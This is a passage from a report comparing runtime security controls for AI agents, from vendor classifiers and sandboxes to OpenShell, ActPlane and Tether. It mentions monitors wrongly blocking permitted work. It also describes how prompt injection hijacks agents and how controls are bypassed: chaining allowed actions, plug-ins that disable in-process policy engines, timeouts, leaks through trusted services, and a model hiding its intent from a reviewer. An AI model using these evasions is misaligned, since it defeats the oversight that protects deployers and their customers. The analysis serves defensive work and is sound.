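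Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval, the agent had done something the user hadn't explicitly asked for that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%. But users chose their own mode, and they may well have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, reports at least one block in about 10% of its sessions. Anthropic counts this as evidence that the classifier works, but unless we know how many of those blocks were correct, it could equally mean that the classifier is blocking legitimate actions.

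### Codex starts with the sandbox

OpenAI relies less on judging individual actions. Its *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers, a sandbox that limits what a command can do and an approval policy that determines when Codex has to stop and ask. According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model* (2026), earlier versions combined the two layers in three presets. The layers are now separate settings, so a company can turn off the prompts and keep the sandbox.

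By default, commands that Codex runs on a developer's machine can write only to the current project and temporary folders, and can't reach the network. The operating system enforces these limits through Seatbelt on macOS and through bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux, so they apply to whatever a script does after it starts, even if nobody has read the script. Codex also keeps its own settings folder and the project's version control data read-only, so the agent can't loosen the policy for its next session.

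Tools that the user adds through MCP are outside this sandbox. Codex always asks for approval if such a tool is labeled destructive, but the server's author writes the label, as explained in the previous section.

In late April 2026 OpenAI released Auto-review, which sends most requests to leave the sandbox to a second agent instead of the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

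- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review.
- 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven.
- After four of the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

With manual approval, Codex would have interrupted people 720 times. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because every new capability needs configuring. OpenAI reports that its own staff's agents did 93% of their work inside the sandbox, which suggests that the maintenance is manageable, at least for them.

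In tests with invented cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection. The second figure covers running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data, and it drops to 90.2% when other harms, such as deleting or altering data, are included. OpenAI says the reviewer allowed most of those extra cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that its researchers often agreed.

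Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security. OpenAI's own testers misled it into approving commands, and the company doesn't expect a system of this kind ever to give firm guarantees. It also wouldn't reliably catch a model that was deliberately hiding its intentions, since such a model could write a harmless-looking request or act within the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions. But if the reviewer crashes or times out, Codex doesn't run the action.

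### Hooks for the customer's own checks

With Claude Code's hooks, a deployer's script can receive the details of each tool call before the call runs, block it and give a reason. Anthropic says that if the script returns no decision, the call still goes through the normal permission checks. A hook can also send the call over HTTP to another company's service, which may return the decision, instead of running a local script. An independent supplier can therefore write and run the policy without modifying Claude Code.

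Claude Code's hooks resemble Linux's security hooks, except that they check only the tool call and not each file that the resulting program opens.

Companies that use Codex can also write policy by replacing part of the reviewer's instructions. Their version takes precedence over an individual user's, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says that OpenAI limits its own staff's agents to the two sandboxed modes, blocks some network destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

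### When the controls arrived

Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with the command-line version of Codex in April. Auto mode launched on 24 March 2026, according to Gaugr, a software blog.

| Product | Control | Introduced | Time after product's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Approval prompts | February 2025 | None |
| | Hooks | June 2025 | 4 months |
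| | Sandbox | October 2025 | 8 months |
| | Auto mode, as an option | March 2026 | 13 months |
| | Auto mode, as the default on most individual and team plans | August 2026 | Nearly 18 months |
| Codex | Approval settings, and a sandbox on macOS | April 2025 | None |
| | Auto-review | April 2026 | 12 months |

Both products could ask for approval from the first day, and Codex could already cut commands off from the network on a Mac, so security didn't simply come after capability. Controls that users would tolerate came later. Approval prompts are quick to build, but they leave the user to judge each command. Both companies then found that users had responded by writing very broad rules or turning the checks off, so they built classifiers to get those users to accept checks again.

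### The case for leaving it to the vendor

The Frontier Model Forum calls the harness a "natural control point" for monitoring, verification, logging and enforcement, because the agent's actions pass through it. This is a reason to put the check in the harness, and its maker is well placed to write it. NVIDIA objects to giving the harness the final say, as discussed with the products in the next section.

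Vendors can see the full context of an action, which supporters of built-in enforcement cite as another advantage. Anthropic's experience suggests that this access matters less than it sounds. Its classifier did worse on overreaching actions when engineers also gave it the agent's messages and the tool results. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that the user had plainly requested. The version Anthropic chose uses only the user's messages and the tool calls. An outside company could collect these too, because according to Anthropic, hooks run when the user submits a message and before a tool call.

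A stronger advantage is that vendors can reach all their users by default. An independent product protects only the companies that buy it and set it up, while Anthropic could switch on auto mode for most of its individual customers in a week, with a prompt or a pinned setting for those who had already chosen a different mode. It also stopped charging Claude Code users on those plans for the extra processing the classifier requires. Defaults matter even more for agents than they did for antivirus software on Windows, because so many users loosen the settings they are given.

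The vendor can also change the model and the harness together. The Trajectory Labs results are the best evidence for this, since Claude resisted almost every attack before the classifier needed to act. No outside supplier can retrain Claude. The harness also relies on training in smaller ways. When the classifier blocks an action, Anthropic tells the model to accept the boundary in good faith and not look for a way around it, and training can teach a model to follow that instruction.

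Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own work. Among Team and Enterprise customers who have adopted auto mode, users complete about 25% more proposed code changes. Anthropic benefits when agents run for longer with fewer interruptions, so it would probably have wanted fewer approval prompts even if they worked well. Its classifier and its agent are also both Claude models and may share some blind spots, though neither company has published a test of this.

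Vendors don't claim that their built-in controls are enough. Anthropic still advises people to review changes to important live systems themselves. Codex's own check reduces the risk of attacks on the domain name system (DNS) but doesn't remove it, so OpenAI tells customers who expect such attacks to filter traffic at a lower layer as well.

### Agents that run on the vendor's servers

A company that runs Claude Code or Codex on its own machines can add other protections around the agent, but not around one that runs entirely on the vendor's servers, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot.

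*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) sets out an open specification for systems that check an agent's actions before they happen. Errico, an independent researcher, wants these systems to track what happened earlier in the session. For example, an agent may have permission to read customer records and send email, but reading the records and then emailing an outsider could be a data breach. The system can allow or block an action, change its details, refer it to a person, or hold it until more information is available.

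Errico describes four architectures, which differ mainly in what the deployer has to control:

| Architecture | Where the check happens | What the deployer must control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol gateway | In a proxy between the agent and its tools | The network | Misses actions that don't use the protocol, such as shell commands |
| Code in the agent (SDK instrumentation) | In the agent's own software | The agent's code | Misses any call that the programmers forgot to connect |
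| Kernel monitor | In the operating system | The machine | Can't tell what an action is for |
| Vendor integration | On the vendor's servers | Only the policy | Works only as well as the vendor's hook |

The kernel monitor is the hardest to bypass, but Errico considers it insufficient alone because it can't determine whether the user asked for an action. Code inside the agent has access to the most information, including the original request, but it runs in the part of the system that Errico says nobody should trust. He therefore recommends combining the controls, with the kernel monitor catching what the others miss.

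With a hosted agent, the customer controls neither the network nor the code nor the machine, so the first three are impossible. Only the vendor can pause the agent at the right moment. Errico lists what the vendor has to provide:

- a hook that runs before every action with an effect, and makes the agent wait for the answer
- the power to block, change or hold the action according to that answer
- enough information to judge it, at least the tool, the operation, its details, the user and the session
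- records of each decision that the customer can keep
- a setting that blocks the action if the customer's policy service doesn't respond in time

The most important requirement is that the vendor waits for the customer's system to respond before acting. If the vendor only notifies the customer and carries on, the email will be sent before the customer's system can reject it. Even with a perfect policy, the customer has to trust the vendor to call the hook on every code path to a tool. The researchers who found missing hooks in Linux could read the kernel's source code, but customers of a hosted agent usually cannot check.

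Hosted agents can still have good protection. Codex's cloud version runs in containers that OpenAI manages. The setup phase can use the network and any secret keys the task needs. OpenAI then removes the keys, and the agent works offline unless the customer has enabled internet access. When the cloud version launched in May 2025, the agent had no internet access while it worked. OpenAI added the option the following month. Apple did something similar on a larger scale with the App Store, holding back the riskier capability until it had controls in place.

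But OpenAI chooses these controls, and customers can adjust only the settings it exposes. Moving a product they already use to the vendor's servers can also change which of their rules apply. Anthropic notes that cloud sessions of Claude Code read only some of the settings files that local sessions read, so a company should check whether its policy still applies in the cloud.

Errico suggests checking actions at the customer's own tools if a vendor offers no suitable hook. For example, a company's database can block an agent from reading customer records, whoever hosts the agent. This doesn't help with tools owned by the vendor or someone else.

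Errico recognises that vendors have little reason to build these hooks until customers demand them, and that customers find it hard to demand them without a standard to cite. He hopes AARM will become that standard, and compares it to OAuth. But AARM doesn't yet define the messages that a vendor and a policy service would exchange, so two companies could both follow it and still not be able to connect their products.

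### Agents in web browsers

Some vendors put an agent in the browser, where it can read pages, click and fill in forms on the user's behalf. The Frontier Model Forum cites a rule of thumb that an agent is dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. A browser agent can easily have all three, since the user may be logged in to a bank in one tab and reading a stranger's web page in another.

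Ordinary browsers have a same-origin policy, which stops a script on one website from reading the user's data on another. The security company Trail of Bits reports in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* that several browsers with agents lacked an equivalent separation. The agent used the user's logins on every site it visited, so instructions from one site could make it retrieve private data from another and send it out. Trail of Bits doesn't name the browsers because the vendors declined to take part in coordinated disclosure, in which researchers and a vendor agree on when to publish a flaw. Users therefore can't tell whether their browser was affected.

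As a quick remedy, Trail of Bits suggests running the agent's tools in a separate browser that isn't logged in to anything. The Forum mentions that some developers already offer a logged-out mode. This mode is both safe and inconvenient because the agent can't use any of the user's accounts unless the user signs in again.

In the longer term, Trail of Bits would extend the same-origin policy to the agent. The browser would keep a list of the sites and files whose content had entered the conversation:

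- With nothing on the list, the agent could send requests anywhere.
- With one site on the list, it could send requests only to that site.
- With more than one, it could send none, because nobody could tell which source had influenced the model.

This is a hard limit that doesn't depend on recognising an attack. Taken literally, though, it would stop an agent that had opened one shop's website from opening another to compare prices, which is the sort of errand people want a browser agent for. Trail of Bits accepts that the design needs more research. The browser's maker will have to build most of any final version, because the logins and the list of sites are inside the browser.

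### What vendors disclose about their testing

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting AI systems while they run, and found that major providers already had the technology for 15 of them in commercial use. Ansari stresses that this rating measures whether the technology exists, not how well it withstands an adversary, which customers who depend on built-in controls need to know.

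Few vendors publish information that would help customers judge their agents' security controls. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 prominent agents by researchers at Cambridge, MIT and other institutions, found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Anthropic and OpenAI are unusually open about their classifiers by comparison, although Anthropic chose and paid for the outside tests it reports. A vendor that publishes nothing may still have tested its agent thoroughly, but customers who can't inspect a hosted agent's controls must rely mostly on what the vendor publishes.

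## Open-source enforcement outside the agent

Companies that run agents on their own machines can add checks that the agent's vendor didn't write. NVIDIA and Microsoft released open-source software for this in March and April 2026, and researchers have published stricter designs. The products differ mainly in where they check an action, and a hypothetical attack shows how much that matters.

### A support ticket with an instruction in it

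An online shop uses an agent to answer support tickets. The agent looks up orders in customers.csv, a copy of the customer table that the shop refreshes nightly. It replies through a hosted helpdesk service, runs short scripts to work with spreadsheets, and posts a daily status report on GitHub.

One ticket complains about a late parcel, then tells the agent to export all customer records to a web address, and the model follows that instruction. The shop now depends on a check outside the model to stop the export. That check could be a policy library in the agent's own process (a running program with its own memory), a gateway on the agent's network path, or rules in the operating system.

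### A policy library inside the agent's process

Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* presents a set of packages under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change the code. The main package is a policy engine that developers load into the agent's program. The toolkit attaches to existing hooks in frameworks for building agents, such as LangChain. Microsoft says 99% of checks take less than 0.1 milliseconds.

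Suppose the model calls a tool named export_customers. mosiddi (2026), in *Agent Governance Toolkit*, describes for Microsoft how the engine handles such a call:

1. It compares the tool's name and arguments with the deployer's rules. A rule might forbid the tool, limit the agent to 100 calls a minute or require two people to approve any export.
2. A classifier estimates what the call is for, in case a dangerous call has harmless wording. Data theft is one of its categories.
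3. Depending on the policy, the engine blocks a suspect call, sends it to a person or lowers the agent's trust level.

A direct export fails at the first step if somebody has written a rule against it. The rate limit is less useful because it does nothing if one call returns the whole file. Even if the agent has to fetch records one at a time, at 100 a minute, a shop with 50,000 customer records would lose them all in a little over eight hours.

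The agent can also get past the engine by combining actions that are each allowed, such as reading a database and then sending a message. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* acknowledges that the toolkit doesn't detect malicious sequences of this kind, or prompt injection that corrupts the agent's reasoning. This seems to conflict with Microsoft's claim in its launch post that the toolkit addresses all ten of the main agent risks listed by OWASP, a software security non-profit, including goal hijacking. Presumably Microsoft meant that the engine may block a hijacked agent's actions.

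Scripts are a bigger gap because the library, like the harness, can't track what a script does after it starts. It can only allow or forbid the whole script.

### Sharing a process with the agent

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) raises the more basic objection that even the most capable governance products are ordinary application code, and that Microsoft's policy engine shares a "single process trust boundary" with the agent it is supposed to control.

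Code in a process can generally read and change anything in that process's memory. If an attacker gets the agent to load a malicious plug-in, the plug-in could switch off the policy engine and then call the export tool. The injected line in the ticket can't do this by itself, because a model only produces text. The attacker also needs to run code in the agent's process, but agents routinely load plug-ins.

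Microsoft doesn't really dispute this. According to the toolkit's own documentation, quoted by Zou and colleagues, it offers "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation". In May, Microsoft (2026) presented the shared process as a convenience, since developers can keep their existing agent and tools. The documentation recommends running agents in separate containers for isolation, according to the guide *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*. mosiddi also describes running the engine in its own container next to the agent's, where the agent can't alter the engine's memory. But a compromised agent could still contact a service directly unless the deployer blocks every route that avoids the engine.

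The criticism is fair when applied to the default setup, but deployers can fix much of the problem if they read the documentation. They may not realise they need to if they read only the launch post, because the post calls the engine "the kernel for AI agents".

### A gateway on the network path

A gateway runs outside the agent's process. NVIDIA's OpenShell is an open-source runtime that limits the agent's files and programs and filters its network connections, and the network filter acts as a gateway. *NVIDIA Launches OpenShell Runtime for Safer Autonomous AI Agents* (Ellis, 2026) dates OpenShell to 16 March 2026.

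OpenShell has to be running before the agent starts. NVIDIA describes an orchestrator that requests a runtime with a policy from OpenShell. The harness then starts inside that runtime, along with its plug-ins, MCP servers and scripts. If the agent starts a second agent, the second agent gets its own runtime, with limits it can't exceed. NVIDIA rejects offering the runtime to the agent as a tool, because the agent might not use it.

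The shop's policy allows connections to the helpdesk service and GitHub. When the agent's script tries to send customers.csv to the attacker's address, OpenShell refuses the connection because it blocks anything the policy doesn't allow. The log records the destination, the program and the reason, according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell* (2026). OpenShell would also refuse the connection if the agent used a tool or a program it had just downloaded.

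NVIDIA also recommends keeping credentials out of the agent's reach. The helpdesk service accepts replies only with the shop's secret key. If the agent has that key, the attacker can use the injected line to request the key instead of the records, then use it from their own computer, where the shop's gateway has no effect. If the runtime keeps the key and adds it to approved requests, the agent can still send replies but cannot reveal the key. NVIDIA considers this safer than giving the agent a key with narrow permissions.

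The filter's main weakness is that it doesn't stop leaks through permitted destinations. If the ticket tells the agent to put the records in the daily status report, the upload goes to GitHub, which the policy allows. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) classes OpenShell's rules as stateless, meaning that their decisions don't depend on what the agent did earlier. OpenShell could hide customers.csv from the agent, but then the agent couldn't look up any orders.

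### ActPlane: operating-system rules that follow the data

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, describe an open-source system that enforces rules inside the Linux kernel, partly through its security hooks. It can check each file that a script opens and each connection it makes, and it keeps track of where data has been. In the shop, a rule could attach a label to customers.csv and forbid any program with that label to go online. The export would then fail as follows:

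1. A script opens customers.csv and acquires the label.
2. It writes the records into report.txt, which acquires the label too.
3. A second program opens report.txt to upload it, and acquires the label.
4. That program tries to connect to GitHub. The kernel refuses, and ActPlane tells the agent why.

When an action would break a rule, ActPlane can block it, end the program just afterwards or only send the agent a message. An export calls for blocking, since ending the program afterwards may be too late. The agent can add stricter rules while it works but can't weaken those the shop loaded before it started, so an injected instruction can't remove them.

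Zheng and colleagues tested 38 rules from real coding projects, such as running the tests before committing a change. For each rule, an AI agent produced two compliant runs and three violations. One violation used a direct tool call, one used a script, and one hid the forbidden step in a harmless-looking file. The researchers replayed all 190 runs, let the agent continue for up to five steps, and had a language model judge the outcome. A violation counted as resolved only if the agent then complied.

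| System | Correct outcomes (of 190) | Violations resolved (of 114) | Compliant runs disrupted (of 76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model judging each tool call | 48.4% | 44 | 28 |
| Fixed patterns applied to tool calls | 45.3% | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES, which tracks data between tool calls | 48.9% | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 18 |

The first three systems did about as well as ActPlane on direct tool calls but caught almost none of the hidden violations. That is good evidence for checking below the level of the tool call.

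The scoring is better suited to testing project rules than theft prevention, because a block that leaves the agent confused can count as a failure even if it kept the data in. Full ActPlane disrupted 24% of compliant runs, while the version without explanations disrupted only one run. The paper attributes 17 of the 18 disruptions to overly broad rules, but both versions presumably used the same rules, so the explanations may have discouraged agents from doing permitted work.

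When the researchers showed the rule-writing agent the failures and let it revise its rules once, ActPlane resolved 26 of the 28. They reran only the failures, so they didn't test whether the new rules would also block harmless work more often.

A second test, closer to the support desk's situation, used 361 workplace tasks that lead an agent towards something unsafe, such as stealing credentials or wiping a system's settings. Without enforcement, the agent did something unsafe in 106 of them. ActPlane prevented 78 of these (74%), but it also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had ended safely without it. An AI agent had written the rules for each task in advance, from the task description. This favoured ActPlane, because the descriptions themselves asked for the unsafe action. Whoever writes the shop's rules won't have that hint, because the instruction to export arrives later, in a ticket.

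ActPlane adds little overhead. With 32 rules, it slowed a replay of agent work by 1.9% and a build of the Linux kernel by 6.5%. With 100 rules, the slowdown stayed within 8.4%. Opening a file took 13.4 microseconds instead of 0.58, but this delay is tiny compared with the seconds a model takes to respond.

### Tether: a verified policy with a memory

Tether, a research prototype from Google, also follows data from file to file, but it checks what a command does before applying its effects. It runs the command in a disposable layer over the file system, records its system calls and holds its network requests at a local proxy. It then translates the record into simple actions such as "copy" and "upload" and compares them with the policy. If the policy allows them all, Tether saves the file changes and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

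The policy uses labels in order of strictness, such as Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret. Let σ(f) be the label of file f, let T be the strictest label on anything the agent has read, and let x ⊔ y mean the stricter of two labels. Leaving aside the labels of folders, the main rules are:

- If the agent reads f, T becomes T ⊔ σ(f).
- If a command copies f to g, σ(g) becomes σ(f).
- The agent may upload f only if T ⊔ σ(f) is Public, or if the destination is approved for sensitive data.

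In the shop, report.txt starts as Public, so the agent can post it on GitHub. If a command then copies customers.csv over it, report.txt becomes Sensitive, and Tether blocks the same upload command it allowed a minute earlier.

These rules are also inconvenient. Once the agent reads a single order to answer a ticket, T is Sensitive for the rest of the run, and the agent can't post even a harmless report on GitHub. The shop also has to approve the helpdesk service for sensitive data, or the agent can't reply to anyone.

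Sistla and colleagues wrote a policy of 24 rules and proved seven guarantees about it with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. One guarantee is that Secret data never leaves the local machine, whatever sequence of allowed actions the agent takes. The proofs cover the policy but not the translation from system calls. If Tether fails to detect that data was copied, the copy doesn't get the label. An AI attacker found gaps of this kind. As the researchers fixed them, its success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions.

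The main evaluation compared Tether with an open-source version of Claude Code's auto mode by replaying recorded runs from two collections of software tasks, some with a malicious side task.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked (of 344) | Harmless runs stopped (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto mode, default rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto mode, with Tether's policy in its instructions | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

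Of Tether's 74 false blocks, 50 stopped changes to protected files that the task hadn't asked for, and seven stopped connections to undeclared sites. The researchers consider these refusals correct, which seems reasonable. The other 17 came from commands such as a search through every file on the disk, which opens secret files even if the agent never uses their contents.

The perfect score covers only runs that Tether can trace fully, which excludes background programs and databases. The researchers also refined the policy by testing it on runs from the benchmarks, an advantage that a policy for a new workplace wouldn't have. Among the replayable runs they left out, 28.2% in one collection and 22.1% in the other involved actions that nobody could judge without understanding the content, such as a malicious change to a file that the agent is allowed to edit.

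When attacks are rare, even a low rate of false blocks can stop far more harmless runs than attacks. If one run in 10,000 were an attack, a 4.7% rate would stop about 470 harmless runs for every attack. The paper reports that the tracing tool slowed the experiments significantly, but gives no figure for Tether's overhead.

### The same export by four routes

| What the agent does | Policy library | Gateway | Operating-system rules that follow data |
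|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a tool that sends the records to an unknown site | Blocks it if a rule covers the tool | Blocks it | Block it |
| Runs a script that does the same | Can only allow or forbid the script | Blocks it | Block it |
| Copies the records into the status report and posts it on GitHub | Allows each step | Allows it | Block it |
| Pastes the records into its reply to the ticket | Can inspect the reply | Allows it | Allow it, or block every reply |

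The library does worst against scripts but is best placed to handle the case in the last row, because the text of the reply is one of the tool's arguments. A rule could refuse any reply that contains more than one customer's email address. Microsoft ships the toolkit with a customer service example that protects payment data and looks for refund fraud. An attacker could still tell the agent to disguise the addresses, so the email rule would catch only careless thefts.

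### The case for an outside supplier

Enforcement outside the agent can cover agents from several vendors. Claude Code, Codex and the open-source agent OpenClaw run unchanged in the OpenShell runtime, so a company that uses all three can apply one policy to them. With built-in controls, it would have to write separate rules for each product and keep them consistent. Red Hat has integrated OpenShell into its AI platform, so deployers can also get the runtime from a company that didn't write it.

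An outside check can also catch attacks that the vendor's classifier misses. If each misses 10% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% get past both. The Tether results suggest that the mistakes do differ, since Tether caught attacks hidden in scripts and auto mode missed them. But both can also make the same mistake. If both treat the helpdesk service as trusted, for example, neither will stop a reply full of customer records.

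NVIDIA, Microsoft and Google are independent of the agent's vendor, but each has its own business to promote, so the argument from conflicts of interest is weaker than it sounds. Anthropic gains when its agents work with fewer interruptions, but NVIDIA sells the chips that agents run on. Futurum Group's *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane* considers it commercially significant that competitors' agents run inside NVIDIA's product. The analysts also warn that companies will be underprotected if they rely only on NemoClaw, NVIDIA's packaged version. Microsoft sells agents and cloud services, and its launch post calls Azure, its own cloud, the "fastest path to production". The Google researchers compared Tether with a competitor's product.

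An open licence helps because it lets other people examine and change the code. Microsoft wrote that agent governance is "too important to be controlled by any single vendor" and hoped to move its Agent Governance Toolkit to a foundation. *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake, advised companies to wait for that move before relying on the toolkit in production.

### Can a harness guard itself?

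NVIDIA argues against leaving security to the harness because "a layer designed to be modified cannot reliably enforce controls against its own modification". Its example is DeepSeek Harness, where developers can replace core functions with plug-ins. If a plug-in can replace the permission prompt, a malicious one can remove it. NVIDIA adds that harness controls rely on assumptions about model behavior that go out of date as models improve.

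NVIDIA's argument is convincing for harnesses of that kind. It applies less well to Codex's sandbox, which OpenAI wrote but the operating system enforces, below the harness. The argument is therefore a good reason to put the final check outside the harness, but it doesn't show that a different company should supply that check. OpenShell does have one practical advantage, because its policy covers MCP servers started inside it, while Codex's sandbox doesn't cover them.

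OpenShell's policy can also change while an agent is running, but in NVIDIA's design the agent itself can't change it. In *Agentao*, by contrast, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) build the permission checks into an open-source harness, which they say gives no formal guarantee of safety.

### What outside checks cost

Errico's objection that kernel monitors can't determine what the user asked for applies to the shop too. Suppose the manager asks the agent to send the customer list to the firm that prints its catalogues. At the operating-system level, this is much like the theft because it involves the same file and program. Somebody has to approve the printer in advance or be available to approve the upload. A classifier in the harness could use the manager's request to distinguish the two. A related gap, which Zou and colleagues point out, is that an injected instruction in a tool's reply is valid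 data and breaks no rule about files or connections.

Writing the policy is hard for the same reason. Zheng and colleagues studied the instructions for agents in 64 coding projects. They found 1,127 rules that software could in principle check, but 73.6% of these depended on facts about the project or the task. To check "Run the tests before committing", for example, the software must know which command runs the tests. An AI agent filled in such details for about three cents a rule, far less than an engineer would cost. But in the 38-rule test, where a different AI agent wrote the rules, badly written rules caused most of ActPlane's errors.

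Microsoft ships sample rules but warns that deployers must adapt them and shouldn't treat any built-in set as complete. Sistla and colleagues note that practical SELinux policies took about five years to develop. A gap in the policy stops legitimate work in OpenShell, which blocks whatever no rule allows, but could have let an attack through in Tether's test, where the policy allowed whatever no rule forbade. Rubinlake expects deciding who owns the policy files to be a bigger burden for most teams than the engine itself. At the shop, the support manager knows which services the agent needs, while the security team knows which of them are dangerous.

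Someone also has to connect the policy check to each agent and maintain the connection. Microsoft's toolkit needs an adapter for each framework, and it grew from seven packages to nine within about a week of its launch. PolicyLayer, a competing vendor, argues on its blog that Claude Desktop and Cursor will never load Microsoft's library, and that a gateway for MCP traffic needs no change to the agent's code. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* agrees that MCP has no built-in point for a policy check, and the toolkit includes its own gateway. But a network gateway has to decrypt web traffic to inspect its contents, and Tether so far does this only for simulated websites. None of these products can run beneath an agent hosted on its vendor's servers.

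The shop also has to decide what happens when the check itself fails. If its gateway crashes and the agent carries on without it, an attacker has a reason to make it crash, but if the agent stops, customers wait for answers. The Tether experiments counted a run as allowed if the tracer timed out. This made little difference to the results because only one attack timed out, after Tether had already blocked it. A real attacker, however, could write a slow script to cause a timeout. NVIDIA recommends that systems switch to a safer state, chosen in advance, when a control is missing or outdated. For the shop, that could mean letting the agent draft replies but not send them.

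Attacks through permitted services are the hardest to stop. The agent must be able to read customer data and send replies, and the attack needs nothing else. NVIDIA lists this among the common gaps, noting that an allowed service can move data or cause effects beyond the controls around the agent. In some of the 28 unsafe tasks that ActPlane missed, the agent uploaded a file or changed a database inside a service that the kernel rules didn't cover. Moving the shop's records from customers.csv to a live database would make the theft harder to stop, because the operating system could detect a connection to the database but not which customers' records came back. Tether can block all database connections, which would prevent the theft but also keep the agent from answering tickets.

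The database itself can restrict the agent to the record of the customer who opened the ticket. Then, even if the model follows the injected line exactly, the attacker will receive only their own address and order history.

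## The Open Secure AI Alliance and the arguments for open infrastructure

NVIDIA publishes OpenShell as open source, and in the summer of 2026 it began to argue that AI security in general should be open. On 27 July it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that develops and shares open tools for protecting software and AI agents. Its members say defenders need systems they can inspect, adapt and run on their own machines. They make this argument for both enforcement software and open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download and run. These are separate questions, because a model is not an enforcement point, whether its weights are open or closed.

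### Who joined and who stayed out

The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) lists 37 founding members of the alliance, including Microsoft, Cisco, IBM, CrowdStrike and Hugging Face, which runs a widely used site for sharing AI models and datasets. Eight days later, NVIDIA reported more than 120 members, and Amazon had just joined.

Within a day of the launch, Muncaster (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* that prominent companies were absent. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI still weren't members in October, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). When asked about OpenAI, Mark Weatherford, NVIDIA's head of cybersecurity policy, said that hundreds of companies were waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them, but he didn't say that OpenAI was one of them.

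The absent companies take part in other open security work. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are founding members of Akrites and helped fund the grants to maintainers that the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in March. Along with NVIDIA, Google and Anthropic were also founding sponsors of the Coalition for Secure AI, which publishes shared guidance and tools, according to *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) by OASIS*.

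The alliance also has a political message. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* asks governments to treat open models as defensive assets and warns against "blanket restrictions" on them. Companies that sell access to closed models have an obvious reason to hesitate before signing that. But this can't fully explain who stayed out, because Meta signed an open letter in July that made the same case for open weights and still didn't join the alliance. HotHardware reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the letter while his company held off from signing, though Tech.eu cites a report that OpenAI and Google did sign it. Anthropic did not sign the letter or join the alliance.

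### What the alliance had delivered by December 2026

At the launch, NVIDIA released the NVIDIA Labs Object-Oriented Agent (NOOA), a research framework for building harnesses. NVIDIA says the framework makes an agent's behaviour easier to test, trace, audit and govern. A good trace helps people investigate an incident but doesn't prevent it.

A week later, NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* listed many more tools from members. Together they cover most of what a deployer would need:

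| Task | Example | Contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Prove which agent is acting | SPIFFE/SPIRE, a system of cryptographic identities | HPE, among others |
| Write rules on what it may do | Cedar, a language for access rules | Amazon |
| Limit what it can reach | OpenShell, and DefenseClaw, which runs on top of it | NVIDIA and Cisco |
| Reconstruct what it did | Agentic AI Detection and Response | Uber |
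| Restore data afterwards | Kanister | Veeam |

Some of these tools are in serious use; Uber's handles more than 200,000 agent sessions a day. But several existed before the alliance did (Cedar since 2023, OpenShell since March 2026), so the list mostly shows what members had already decided to publish. A deployer still has to choose among the tools and connect them.

The alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, at least shows how they might fit together. In its design, the harness is a "guest" that can only request an action, and a separate enforcement layer at the affected system allows, narrows or blocks the request. This is the same idea as the reference monitor, and it matches NVIDIA's view that the harness shouldn't make the final decision. But the site describes each layer in only one line, which is too little detail for two suppliers to build compatible products.

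The alliance's clearest joint product is Model Risk Bench, which NVIDIA developed with Microsoft and other members and released on 1 December. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) describes a set of shared risk definitions, tests and extra training to correct the weaknesses the tests find. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, uses the definitions in a public index that tests models on both harmful and legitimate requests, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. The index should help deployers choose a model. But Model Risk Bench measures and improves behavioural controls, and four months after the launch the members' enforcement tools were still largely separate projects.

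### SAFE and the argument for shared defence

The alliance's other main project is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a plan for companies to report agent incidents and near misses so that others can learn from them. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and others drafted it. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened the draft for comment on 4 August.

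Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that participants would have to disclose certain incidents and keep detailed records of them. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, lists the deadlines:

- **Immediately:** tell any organisation that the agent has affected.
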